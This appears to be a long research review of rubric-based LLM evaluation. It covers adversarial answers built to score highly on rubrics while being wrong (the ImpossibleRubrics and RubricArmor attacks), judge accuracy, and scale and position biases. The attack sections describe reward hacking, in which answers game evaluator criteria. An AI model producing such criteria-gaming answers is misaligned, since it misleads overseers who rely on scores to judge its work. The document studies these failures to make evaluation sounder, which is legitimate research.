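A bad answer can get full marks on a rubric whose items each look sound. The direct test for this defect is to write such an answer, and Fu and colleagues used that test to compare two ways of generating rubrics. In the single-voice method, a model writes the rubric as a general evaluator. In the multi-voice method, the model writes separate lists of items as a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist, and a program then combines the lists and removes exact duplicates.

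Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote both kinds of rubric for 400 prompts. GPT-4o then wrote an answer for each rubric, with instructions to satisfy every criterion but to be poor in every respect the rubric did not cover. It also rated the overall quality of each answer from 0 to 10. A high rating counts in the rubric's favour because it means that GPT-4o had to write a decent answer to meet the criteria, even when trying to do badly. Fu and colleagues conclude that single-voice rubrics are easier to exploit.

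One example asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. The single-voice rubric requires the answer to list all the companies, while the multi-voice rubric requires it to admit that this is impractical and set a narrower scope. The answer shown as passing the single-voice rubric describes only Apple and Amazon. It is a poor answer, but a judge who applied that rubric literally would not pass it, because it leaves out the other companies.

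The example points to a gap in the test, which doesn't confirm that the answers pass before rating them. Using GPT-4o to both write and rate the answers is another weakness, because it can plant only the faults it can come up with and may overlook those same faults when rating. A high score may mean that the rubric is strong, that GPT-4o attacked it badly, or that GPT-4o missed the faults in the answers.

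Multi-voice rubrics are also longer, and a longer list of criteria makes it harder for a bad answer to score well, whoever wrote the list. Fu and colleagues controlled for length in their accuracy tests but not in their attack test. Pooling five single-voice rubrics raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on RewardBench-2 from 40.3% to 43.9%, while using five different roles raised it to 51.2%, so about a third of the gain came from generating more criteria.

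*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) separates these jobs more carefully. Each of its 169 tasks is designed to elicit a conclusion that the supplied documents cannot support, and an honest answer must say that they cannot support it. For each task, a certificate lists the claims that an honest answer may and may not make. The model that writes the rubric sees the task and documents but not the certificate. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer intended to score as high as possible on it. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this attacking answer and a prepared honest one, and Opus 5 checks the attacking answer against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacking answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

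One task requires a single figure for the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no prevention trials and give no such figure. A rubric from Claude Sonnet still awarded 20 points for answering "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials exist. The attacking answer gave 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents support no estimate, scored 36.

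Qin and colleagues tested eleven generators on 150 of the tasks and on a harder set of 45, chosen because at least two of three reference generators had failed on them. Six of the eleven are shown here, with two fixed rubrics for comparison.

| Source of the rubric | Exploited, 150 tasks | Exploited, 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
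| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| Generic rubric that rewards decisive answers | – | 64% |
| Rubric written from the certificate | – | 0% |

Seven generators did no better than the generic rubric on the hard tasks. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can show an attacker exactly which false claim to make. The 0% for the certificate rubrics shows that better criteria are possible for these tasks, but the comparison favours those rubrics because the certificate also decides what counts as a violation.

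Adding a sentence that told generators to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered Sonnet 5's rate on the hard tasks from 67% to 49%, and Opus 5's from 36% to 22%. Only Sonnet 5's improvement was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for testing three generators.

The absolute rates depend heavily on which model checks the certificate. With the rubrics, attacking answers and scores held fixed, the share of the 45 rubrics exploited was 33.3% when Opus 5 checked, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. Whether a rubric fails also depends partly on luck. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, 27 of the 45 tasks had some rubrics that failed and some that held. A generator's average is therefore a poor guide to any one rubric, and a developer has to test the rubric that will be used.

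An attack also shows only how a rubric performs in the worst case. For 18 of the hard tasks, Qin and colleagues had a Sonnet model write five answers without seeing the rubric. In 5 tasks none of the answers was honest, but in the other 13 the answer that scored highest under the generated rubric was always honest. This is reassuring for choosing among a few ordinary answers, but less so for training, which optimizes for high scores much more strongly than picking the best of five does.

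### Repairing what the attack finds

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, which automates both attacking a rubric and repairing it. RubricArmor looks for two kinds of gap. A rubric may omit a requirement. For example, it may check that an answer names Paris as the capital of France but not whether the answer puts Paris in Asia. A rubric may also leave a requirement underspecified, for example by asking for a definition of convergence without saying what a correct definition must contain.

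In each round, an attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion despite a serious fault, and describes the fault. A judge checks that the answer passes. A quality judge, which does not see the rubric, decides whether the fault is present and does substantial harm. If both checks succeed, a repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the fault. The revised rubric must give the bad answer a lower score than before, and a reviewer must agree that the valid requirements remain. The loop stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row with no accepted change.

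Averaged over nine preference tests, RubricArmor chose the better answer 77.09% of the time, compared with 70.11% for rubrics generated directly and 73.97% for the next best method, from *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker described possible faults without writing an answer, and to 72.80% when it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate faults. On JudgeBench the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

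The benefit varies with the model that writes the rubrics. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model in the main experiment, improved from 62.1% to 73.6% on JudgeBench, while GLM-5.1 improved only from 85.4% to 86.3%.

Yang and colleagues tested whether better rubrics lead to better policies by generating rubrics for 2,000 real user requests and training three small models on them. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length.

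| Policy | Before training | Direct rubrics | Best other method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.62 | 18.18 | 22.84 | 24.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.93 | 30.24 | 32.38 | 33.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.95 | 41.73 | 42.15 | 42.43 |

RubricArmor's lead over the best alternative is small, especially for Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three policies. On physicians' criteria for HealthBench's thousand hardest conversations, it again came first for all three policies, by 0.6 to 1.5 points. Fu and colleagues found a similar benefit from multi-voice rubrics, which raised a Qwen2.5-3B policy to 32.1% on those conversations, against 28.7% for the best single-voice method. Better rubrics seem to produce better policies, but neither study shows how much of the gain came from closing gaps the policy would otherwise have exploited.

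RubricArmor uses the same model as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a fault that the model cannot detect will remain after every round. The loop also never scores a good answer, so it relies on the reviewer to detect when a repair has made the rubric too strict. A developer can check for this more directly by scoring the same few good answers after every change.

### One rubric through the whole audit

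Suppose an employee supplies the minutes of a board meeting and asks for a note of at most 100 words, telling staff what the board decided about the office move and when it will happen. The minutes record that the board approved a move to Mill House, that the landlord has not yet agreed a date, and that the current lease ends in June. A model writes this rubric:

- 3 points: is clear and professional
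- 3 points: states the decision and the date of the move
- 2 points: is easy to read
- 2 points: includes at least three details from the minutes

The rubric has several of the listed defects. The first criterion is subjective, and the third largely repeats it. The second bundles two requirements. The fourth rewards details whether or not staff need them, and no criterion checks the word limit. The weights are also wrong, because a note that leaves out both the decision and the date can still earn 7 of the 10 points. A revised rubric gives 4 points for saying that the board approved the move to Mill House, 4 for giving the date, and 2 for staying within 100 words, which a program can count.

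The next step is to write a bad note that passes: "The board has approved our move to Mill House. We move in June, when the lease ends." It scores 10 out of 10, although the minutes give no date for the move. An honest note saying that the date depends on the landlord scores 6. The criterion about the date was misaligned from the start, but this is easy to miss without checking the rubric against the minutes.

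The first repair changes that criterion to "makes clear that the date of the move is not yet settled". The honest note now scores 10 and the June note scores 6. A second attack adds an invented sentence to the honest note: "The office will close for a week in May." That version also scores 10, so the second repair adds a criterion, worth 4 points, that the minutes support everything the note says about the move. The judge must now see the minutes, because it can't check the new criterion without them.

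| Note | Generated rubric | After reading | After first repair | After second repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Moves in June | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Honest, plus an invented closure | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Reading and revising the criteria made them cleaner, but it also increased the margin by which the false note outscored the honest one. Only the attack exposed the wrong assumption. The last check is to score a good note that uses different words, such as "We're off to Mill House once the landlord names a day". If the judge fails it for not using the word "approved", the first criterion is too rigid and needs rewording. Someone also has to decide whether a note that invents an office closure should still get 71% of the marks.

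## Measuring whether the judge applies each criterion correctly

A judge can misapply a sound rubric and still reach the correct total. The repaired rubric for the board-meeting note gives 4 points for the decision, 4 for saying that the date is unsettled, 2 for length and 4 for keeping to the minutes. The note that announces a June move deserves the points for the decision and the length, 6 out of 14. A judge that wrongly passes it on the date and wrongly fails it on the decision also gives it 6, although two of the four verdicts are wrong.

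Checking only which of two answers wins hides even more, because the better answer can win despite several wrong verdicts. Those errors would still mislead a developer who uses the verdicts to decide what to fix. In this case, the developer would rewrite a good sentence about the decision and leave the false date alone. Measuring execution fidelity therefore requires a reference label for every criterion, preferably from people.

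### What to count

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of verdicts that match the labels. It can mislead when most labels are the same. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five judges on 6,853 criteria that physicians had labelled. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree about 77% of the time.

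Two other measures expose such a judge. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, here (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%. Macro-F1 averages an F1 score for each of the two labels:

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

For the label "met", TP is the number of criteria that the judge correctly labels met, FP the number it wrongly labels met, and FN the number it wrongly labels unmet. If 77 of 100 criteria are met, the judge that always passes gets an F1 of 154/(154 + 23) = 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.44. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses macro-F1 for the opposite imbalance, where most criteria are unmet.

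These measures don't show whether a judge's errors are mostly false credit (passing a criterion that the reference fails) or missed credit (failing one that the reference passes). Suppose two judges each agree with the reference labels on 90% of criteria. The first gives false credit on 5% of criteria and misses credit on another 5%, so it passes the same share as the reference. The second judge's errors are all false credit, so the share it passes is 10 percentage points higher than the reference's.

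People need to mark enough criteria to get a usable sample of the rarer label, whether that is "met" or "unmet". If a judge wrongly passes 20% of unmet criteria and the sample contains only 50 of them, the estimate of that error rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

### How well people agree

People don't always agree on the labels. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians judged the same 911 criteria and agreed on 75.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.512.

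Two judges score about 0.7 against individual physicians on HealthBench. GPT-4.1 reaches a macro-F1 of 0.709, which Borgohain and Mariathas attribute largely to disagreement among the physicians, because it limits the score any judge could reach. *MeditronFO* reports 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B on the benchmark's consensus criteria, where the physicians scored 0.672 against one another.

Gemma scored higher than the physicians, but this does not show that it is the better clinician. Suppose each physician independently gives the correct verdict 85% of the time. Two physicians then agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, while a perfect judge would agree with each of them 85% of the time. A judge that agrees with physicians only as often as they agree with each other may therefore be well short of perfect.

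### RubricEval

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 criteria from instruction-following benchmarks. People wrote or checked all the criteria, and nine open models wrote the answers being judged.

Labelling everything by hand would have been expensive, so the team used models to find the difficult cases. Four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) first judged each answer against its whole checklist, and the team discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The four models then judged the remaining criteria one at a time. If they agreed, the criterion went into the Easy set. If they disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, judged it after reading the four explanations. Criteria on which these two agreed formed the Hard set, and the team dropped the rest. People checked 160 labels and agreed with 85.0% of them.

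| Judge | Balanced accuracy, Easy | Balanced accuracy, Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
| o3 | – | 84.8% |

GPT-4o, a common judge in this field, did little better than guessing on the Hard set. Ordinary grading is easier, because it includes the criteria that the team discarded as uncontroversial. The selection also puts the four models that did the sorting at a disadvantage, because each Hard criterion is one that at least one of them got wrong. Their average accuracy in that round therefore could not have exceeded 75%. o3 also had an advantage, because it helped to set the labels. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B is fairer, since neither took part.

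Accuracy also varied with the kind of criterion. GPT-4o correctly judged only 61.3% of criteria about the order of items. A program could often check these criteria instead.

Such errors can change a benchmark's results. Three judges scored the same answers from Qwen2.5-7B on CFBench, a test of how well models follow constraints. When the judges scored the whole checklist at once without giving reasons, the model's score ranged from 55% to 80% depending on the judge. Judging one criterion at a time and giving reasons narrowed the range to 62% to 74%.

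### Research reports and coding logs

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, used human labels throughout. Two groups of annotators independently labelled 2,458 criteria, and the team settled their disagreements. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the criteria, far more than the physicians did, partly because the team had removed subjective and unverifiable ones. Research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens (word fragments), accounted for 1,615 criteria, and logs from coding agents, which averaged 49,400 tokens, accounted for 843.

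On both kinds of work, the best of 18 judges was about as accurate as the annotators. On the reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and the annotators averaged 94.5%. On the coding logs, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% and the annotators 90.5%. Cheaper judges did much worse on the logs. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 89.3% on the reports but 70.8% on the logs, so a developer can't assume that a judge that does well on one kind of work will do well on another. The scores on the logs are also less certain, because only 145 of those criteria were unmet.

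Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of error. In the first, the judge accepts partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion. For example, one criterion required an assistant not to reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to paste a secret key, but cited the hidden rule as its reason. The judge passed the response because it protected the key. In the second kind of error, the judge adds a requirement of its own. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a suitable filter for matches with public code because it did not call the filter a necessary safeguard.

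A judge's strictness also depended on the task. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding logs, where it often treated optional steps as mandatory, and more lenient with reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was stricter with reports than with coding logs.

### False credit and missed credit in candidate judges

Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible training judges with the majority vote of a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The judges and the panel all graded answers that Qwen2.5-7B had written to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions.

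| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False credit, medicine | False credit, science | Missed credit, medicine | Missed credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
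| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

In each domain, the three figures add up to 100% apart from rounding, so the error figures are shares of all verdicts. False credit raises the share of criteria that pass and missed credit lowers it, so in science GPT-4o-mini raises the pass share by 19.8 − 4.4 = 15.4 points. In medicine the increase is only 3.5 points, because more of its errors cancel out.

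The errors are much larger as a share of the credit awarded. If the panel passed 30% of the science criteria, which is close to the untrained policy's reference score, GPT-4o-mini would pass 45.4%, and 44% of those passes (19.8/45.4) would be false.

Choosing a judge by agreement alone can also favour the more biased one. In medicine, GPT-5-mini agrees with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B, but it raises the pass share by 6.3 points, compared with 0.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. Repeating the test would not reveal this bias. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini's verdicts matched one another on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs, so most of its errors probably recur.

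MeditronFO found that the difference between judges varies with the type of criterion, so subtracting a fixed number of points from the scores doesn't correct them. False credit can also grow during training as the policy learns what the judge will accept.

The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of verdicts, but the members reached a macro-F1 of only 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 against medical and science experts, who labelled about 3,200 criteria in each domain. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so these scores are no evidence that the panel members are better judges than it is. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5. The experts had labelled answers from older GPT-4 models to different questions, so the panel's accuracy on the Qwen answers may differ.

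### Wrong decisions from a correct rubric

Pairwise judging adds another step where a judge can go wrong. RubricBench asked judges to choose the better of two answers, and Zhang and colleagues describe four ways the judges failed even with human-written rubrics.

- **Treating a must-have as optional.** The rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer did not supply it, then chose that answer for its better explanation.
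- **Changing the priorities.** A task required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. One answer used a fictional player, and the other wasn't a screenplay. The judge counted criteria and chose the answer with the fictional player because it met four of the five.
- **Inventing a tie-break.** Two answers about drinking water met every criterion. The judge preferred one for promoting healthier habits, which the rubric didn't mention.
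- **Resisting rejection.** In a case based on the request for a complete SQL converter, one answer's code would not compile and the other left the conversion logic as comments. The judge chose the code that compiled instead of rejecting both.

In the code-replacement case, the judge had assessed the criterion correctly, so a test of single verdicts would have missed the failure. A program that calculates the result from the verdicts can't leave out a failed criterion, and it would return a tie for the two answers about water. The quarterback case is partly due to the rubric, which assigns no priorities, so counting criteria is a reasonable way to use it. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking requirements as hard or soft, or stating weights.

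### One criterion at a time, with reasons

In RubricEval, GPT-4.1 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.2% when it judged each criterion in a separate request and gave its reasons first, and 70.4% when it judged the whole checklist in one request. The design exaggerates this gap, because the Easy set consists of criteria on which GPT-4.1 and the other three models disagreed when they saw the whole checklist but agreed when they saw one criterion at a time. On the Hard set, the gap was only 4.2 points.

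Peng and colleagues found that the effect of judging several criteria in one request depends on the material. With coding logs, GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points when it judged two criteria per request and 35.4 points when it judged five. With research reports, the changes for six judges ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. For Mahmoud and colleagues' medical answers, judging each criterion in a separate request changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points. Combining criteria to save requests is therefore sensible for short answers but risky for long logs.

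Asking for reasons before the verdict raised balanced accuracy in RubricEval by 6.7 to 9.0 points. The order may matter for weaker judges. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B against the majority vote of three stronger models. Giving the verdict before the reasons produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. The judges recognized more of the met criteria than when they gave reasons first, but they also wrongly passed more unmet ones. Giving the verdict first may sometimes work better because a weak judge's mistaken reasoning can lead it to a mistaken verdict.

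Rao and Callison-Burch require the judge to give a short explanation with each verdict, citing evidence from the answer. A person can then check the cited passage, although the explanation may be a rationalisation and not the cause of the verdict.

Giving judges a stricter instruction helps less reliably. Peng and colleagues told judges to pass a criterion only if the evidence was explicit and complete. On coding logs, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

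Five graded examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% in Rao and Callison-Burch's test on university chemistry answers. They corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. An earlier study reached 86.8% by training a small language model on human grades from the same collection. Developers who already have many human labels may therefore do better to train a dedicated judge.

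### Gates and abstention

A hard gate rejects any answer with a fatal fault, so a judge can't let good style make up for it. *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses two rubrics to assess whether a chatbot's replies seem human. One contains yes-or-no vetoes for faults such as invented facts and safety breaches, and the other scores quality. Because the rubrics are separate, the first can be designed to catch every fatal fault and the second to make fine distinctions. A gate that rarely misses a fault will probably also reject some good answers.

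Abstaining makes sense when the judge has no way to check a criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch's software allows the verdict "cannot assess", and the developer decides how it affects the score. Suppose the judge of the board-meeting note doesn't have the minutes, which it needs to check a 4-point criterion, and the note meets all the other criteria. The score is 10/10 if that criterion is left out and 10/14, or 0.71, if it counts as zero. Leaving it out is fairer if the judge lacks a document, but it would be a bad rule in training if the policy could get full marks by making claims that nobody can check.

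### Votes and panels

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority vote removes some random errors. If the judge is right about a criterion 80% of the time, a majority of three independent votes is right 90% of the time, but if it is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 22% of the time. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. On coding logs, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 3.3 points from three votes and 4.0 from nine. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points from three votes but lost 3.6 with nine, because it was usually wrong on a fifth of the criteria and more votes reinforced those errors.

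Different models offer more protection if they make different mistakes. On average, the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs.

Confident errors overlap much more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a specialised decision model had made with high confidence. Three language models judged the same items and repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Some of these shared errors may be due to questionable labels. For six of 12 confident errors that another decision model made on essays, the label was the average of two people's ratings, rounded up.

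A panel can also show where human checking is most useful. On a set with human labels, the four models that sorted RubricEval's criteria were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed. When they disagreed, their majority was right only 69.5% of the time, and o3 alone did better, at 79.9%. A small labelling budget is therefore well spent on disputed criteria, provided that people also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because errors shared by all the models would otherwise go unnoticed.

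## How wording, order, scale and authorship change the judge's scores

Human labels reveal a judge's errors, but they are expensive. A cheaper check is to change something that should not affect the score, such as the order of the score descriptions, and count how many scores change. A judge that fails this check is reacting to something other than the answer, but one that passes can still be consistently wrong.

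The count of changed scores needs a baseline, because a judge can give different scores to the same prompt, even at the settings that make its output least random. If 12% of scores change after a reordering, but 7% change when the same prompt is rerun, the reordering accounts for about 5 percentage points. Some of the largest published figures lack this correction.

### Order, labels and reference answers

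Several of these tests use a graded scale instead of yes-or-no criteria. The prompt describes what earns each score from 1 to 5, and the judge picks a score. While working on a financial advice assistant, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) found that adding one example of a 4-point answer to the judge's prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers. This problem led to their paper, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*.

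They then changed three parts of the prompt. They listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals, and attached a reference answer with a score. The table shows the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers with human ratings.

| Judge | 5 listed first | Random order | Letter grades | Roman numerals | Full-mark reference |
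|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |

Most scores that changed moved by one point. Li and colleagues did not measure how often scores change when the judge is rerun with nothing changed, so these figures overstate the effects by an unknown amount.

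The judges' correlation with human ratings barely showed this instability. Listing 5 first changed 46% of Qwen3-8B's scores, yet its correlation rose slightly, from 0.509 to 0.522. A developer who checked only the correlation would miss that nearly half of the scores depended on the layout.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues suggest unconventional formats, such as descending order or letter grades, and warn against random order. Their data only weakly support this advice. On BiGGen Bench, letter grades slightly helped DeepSeek-V3 but slightly hurt GPT-4o, and random order gave GPT-4o a higher correlation than any other order or label (0.595, compared with 0.567 for the usual format).

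Unlike the other changes, a reference answer gives the judge new information. Full-mark references brought the judges' scores closer to human scores, so many of the changes in the last column were probably corrections. References with scores of 1 to 4 pulled the scores of DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models towards the reference's own score. Developers who use a reference answer should therefore choose one that deserves full marks.

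### Position bias and balanced permutation

A list of score descriptions resembles a multiple-choice question, and a judge may favour an option because of its position in the list. This bias is hard to detect in ordinary scores because the last option is usually 5. If a judge often picks it, the judge may favour the last position or the answers may be good.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separate the two explanations with balanced permutation. They show the judge the same answer under several orders of the list, chosen so that each score appears equally often in each place. A five-point scale takes ten orders, made by rotating the list 1-2-3-4-5 and its reverse. A three-point scale takes six. Suppose a judge cannot decide between 2 and 3 and takes whichever comes first:

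| Order of the list | Judge's score | Its place in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Second |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | First |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | First |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | First |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | First |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | Second |

Across the six orders, the judge picks the score listed first four times, the one listed second twice and the one listed third never. A judge with a firm opinion would pick each position twice, whatever that opinion was. Averaging also corrects the score. The judge would always give 2 with the usual order, but its average over all six orders is 2.5, which reflects its indecision.

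Xu and colleagues tested six open models on four datasets of chatbot answers, stories and news summaries. On a five-point scale, an unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. The table gives the results for the news summaries. Its last column shows how often the best of four candidate summaries changed when the researchers averaged the scores from ten orders instead of using only the usual one.

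| Judge | Picks first place | Picks last place | Best candidate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 41.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 26.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 33.2% |

The direction of the bias depends on the model. GPT-OSS-20B favours the first place, Gemma-3-27B the last, and GPT-OSS-120B neither.

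Across the three datasets with competing candidates, the best candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts when scores were averaged over ten orders instead of taken from one. Xu and colleagues attribute this to order alone, but position bias can't explain all of it, because the best candidate changed on 38.2% of the summary comparisons even for GPT-OSS-120B. Ties may explain part of the rest, because a single order produces only whole numbers. Two summaries could both score 4 under one order but average 3.9 and 4.1 over ten. Comparing two single orders would have better tested how much the choice of order matters.

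Averaging scores over different orders improved their correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by up to 0.083, mostly for strongly biased judges. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%.

Changes to the prompt helped less. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, and rewriting the list as prose made the bias about a fifth stronger. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by a third. Five of the six judges were more biased with a two-option scale than with a five-option one.

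The order of the criteria also affects the scores when a judge applies several in one request. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's average score depended significantly on its position. Qwen3.5-9B rated stories 0.52 points above its average for engagement when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth. Averaging over different orders helps here too, but judging one criterion per request removes the problem.

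### Reversed scales

A scale can also be reversed, so that 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor. This differs from listing 5 first, which doesn't change what each number means. A judge that follows the descriptions should give an excellent answer 5 on the normal scale and 1 on the reversed one. Subtracting the reversed score from 6 makes the two comparable.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested seven judges this way on five benchmarks. Each judge scored the answers twice on the normal scale and once on the reversed one. The measure of bias is

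excess disagreement = agreement between the two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

| Judge, news summaries | Two normal runs | Normal and reversed | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 points |

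Gemma-4-31B gives nearly identical results when nothing changes, so the reversal must cause most of its disagreement. Without this baseline, Gemma would look almost as robust as GPT-5.4. The first column also gives a rough idea of how much of the instability that Li and colleagues found could be ordinary variation.

Excess disagreement was positive in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. On a ten-point scale, it reached 33.3 points for Gemma-4-31B. Using a bigger model didn't reliably reduce it, since the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did worse than the 27-billion-parameter one on four of the five benchmarks. When scoring summaries, six of the seven judges were least affected on factual consistency, which they could check against the source article. They were more affected on coherence and relevance, which call for a more general impression.

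Kim and colleagues recommend averaging the scores from one normal run and one reversed run. Compared with a single normal run, this improved correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations and accuracy in choosing between answers in 17 of 21. However, two runs of any kind tend to beat one. When the mixed average was compared with two normal runs and with two reversed runs, it did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of 20 combinations.

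For Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, averaging a normal-scale run with a reversed-scale run was 2.84 points more accurate than averaging two normal runs, but only 0.19 points more accurate than averaging two reversed ones. This judge was more accurate with the reversed scale. Averaging both directions saves a developer from choosing one arbitrarily, but it has no other proven advantage.

### Equivalent wording

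Yes-or-no verdicts avoid most problems with scales, but they still depend on how someone words the rubric. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied judges that read a log of an AI agent's actions, along with a set of safety rules, and return "safe" or "unsafe". They set three requirements:

- Semantic invariance: rewording the rules without changing their meaning should not change the verdict.
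- Threshold invariance: relaxing the rules should change verdicts from unsafe to safe, not the other way round, and in proportion to the change.
- Calibration under ambiguity: any instability should fall mainly on cases where people also disagree.

For the first test, a language model reworded the rules by restructuring the sentences, substituting synonyms, or moving the exceptions into a section at the start. Three people had to agree that each new version had the same force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default and threshold as the original. The table shows how many more verdicts changed, in percentage points, after rewording than on a rerun with the original wording. The last column gives the rerun rate.

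| Judge | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions first | Changed on rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 6.3% |

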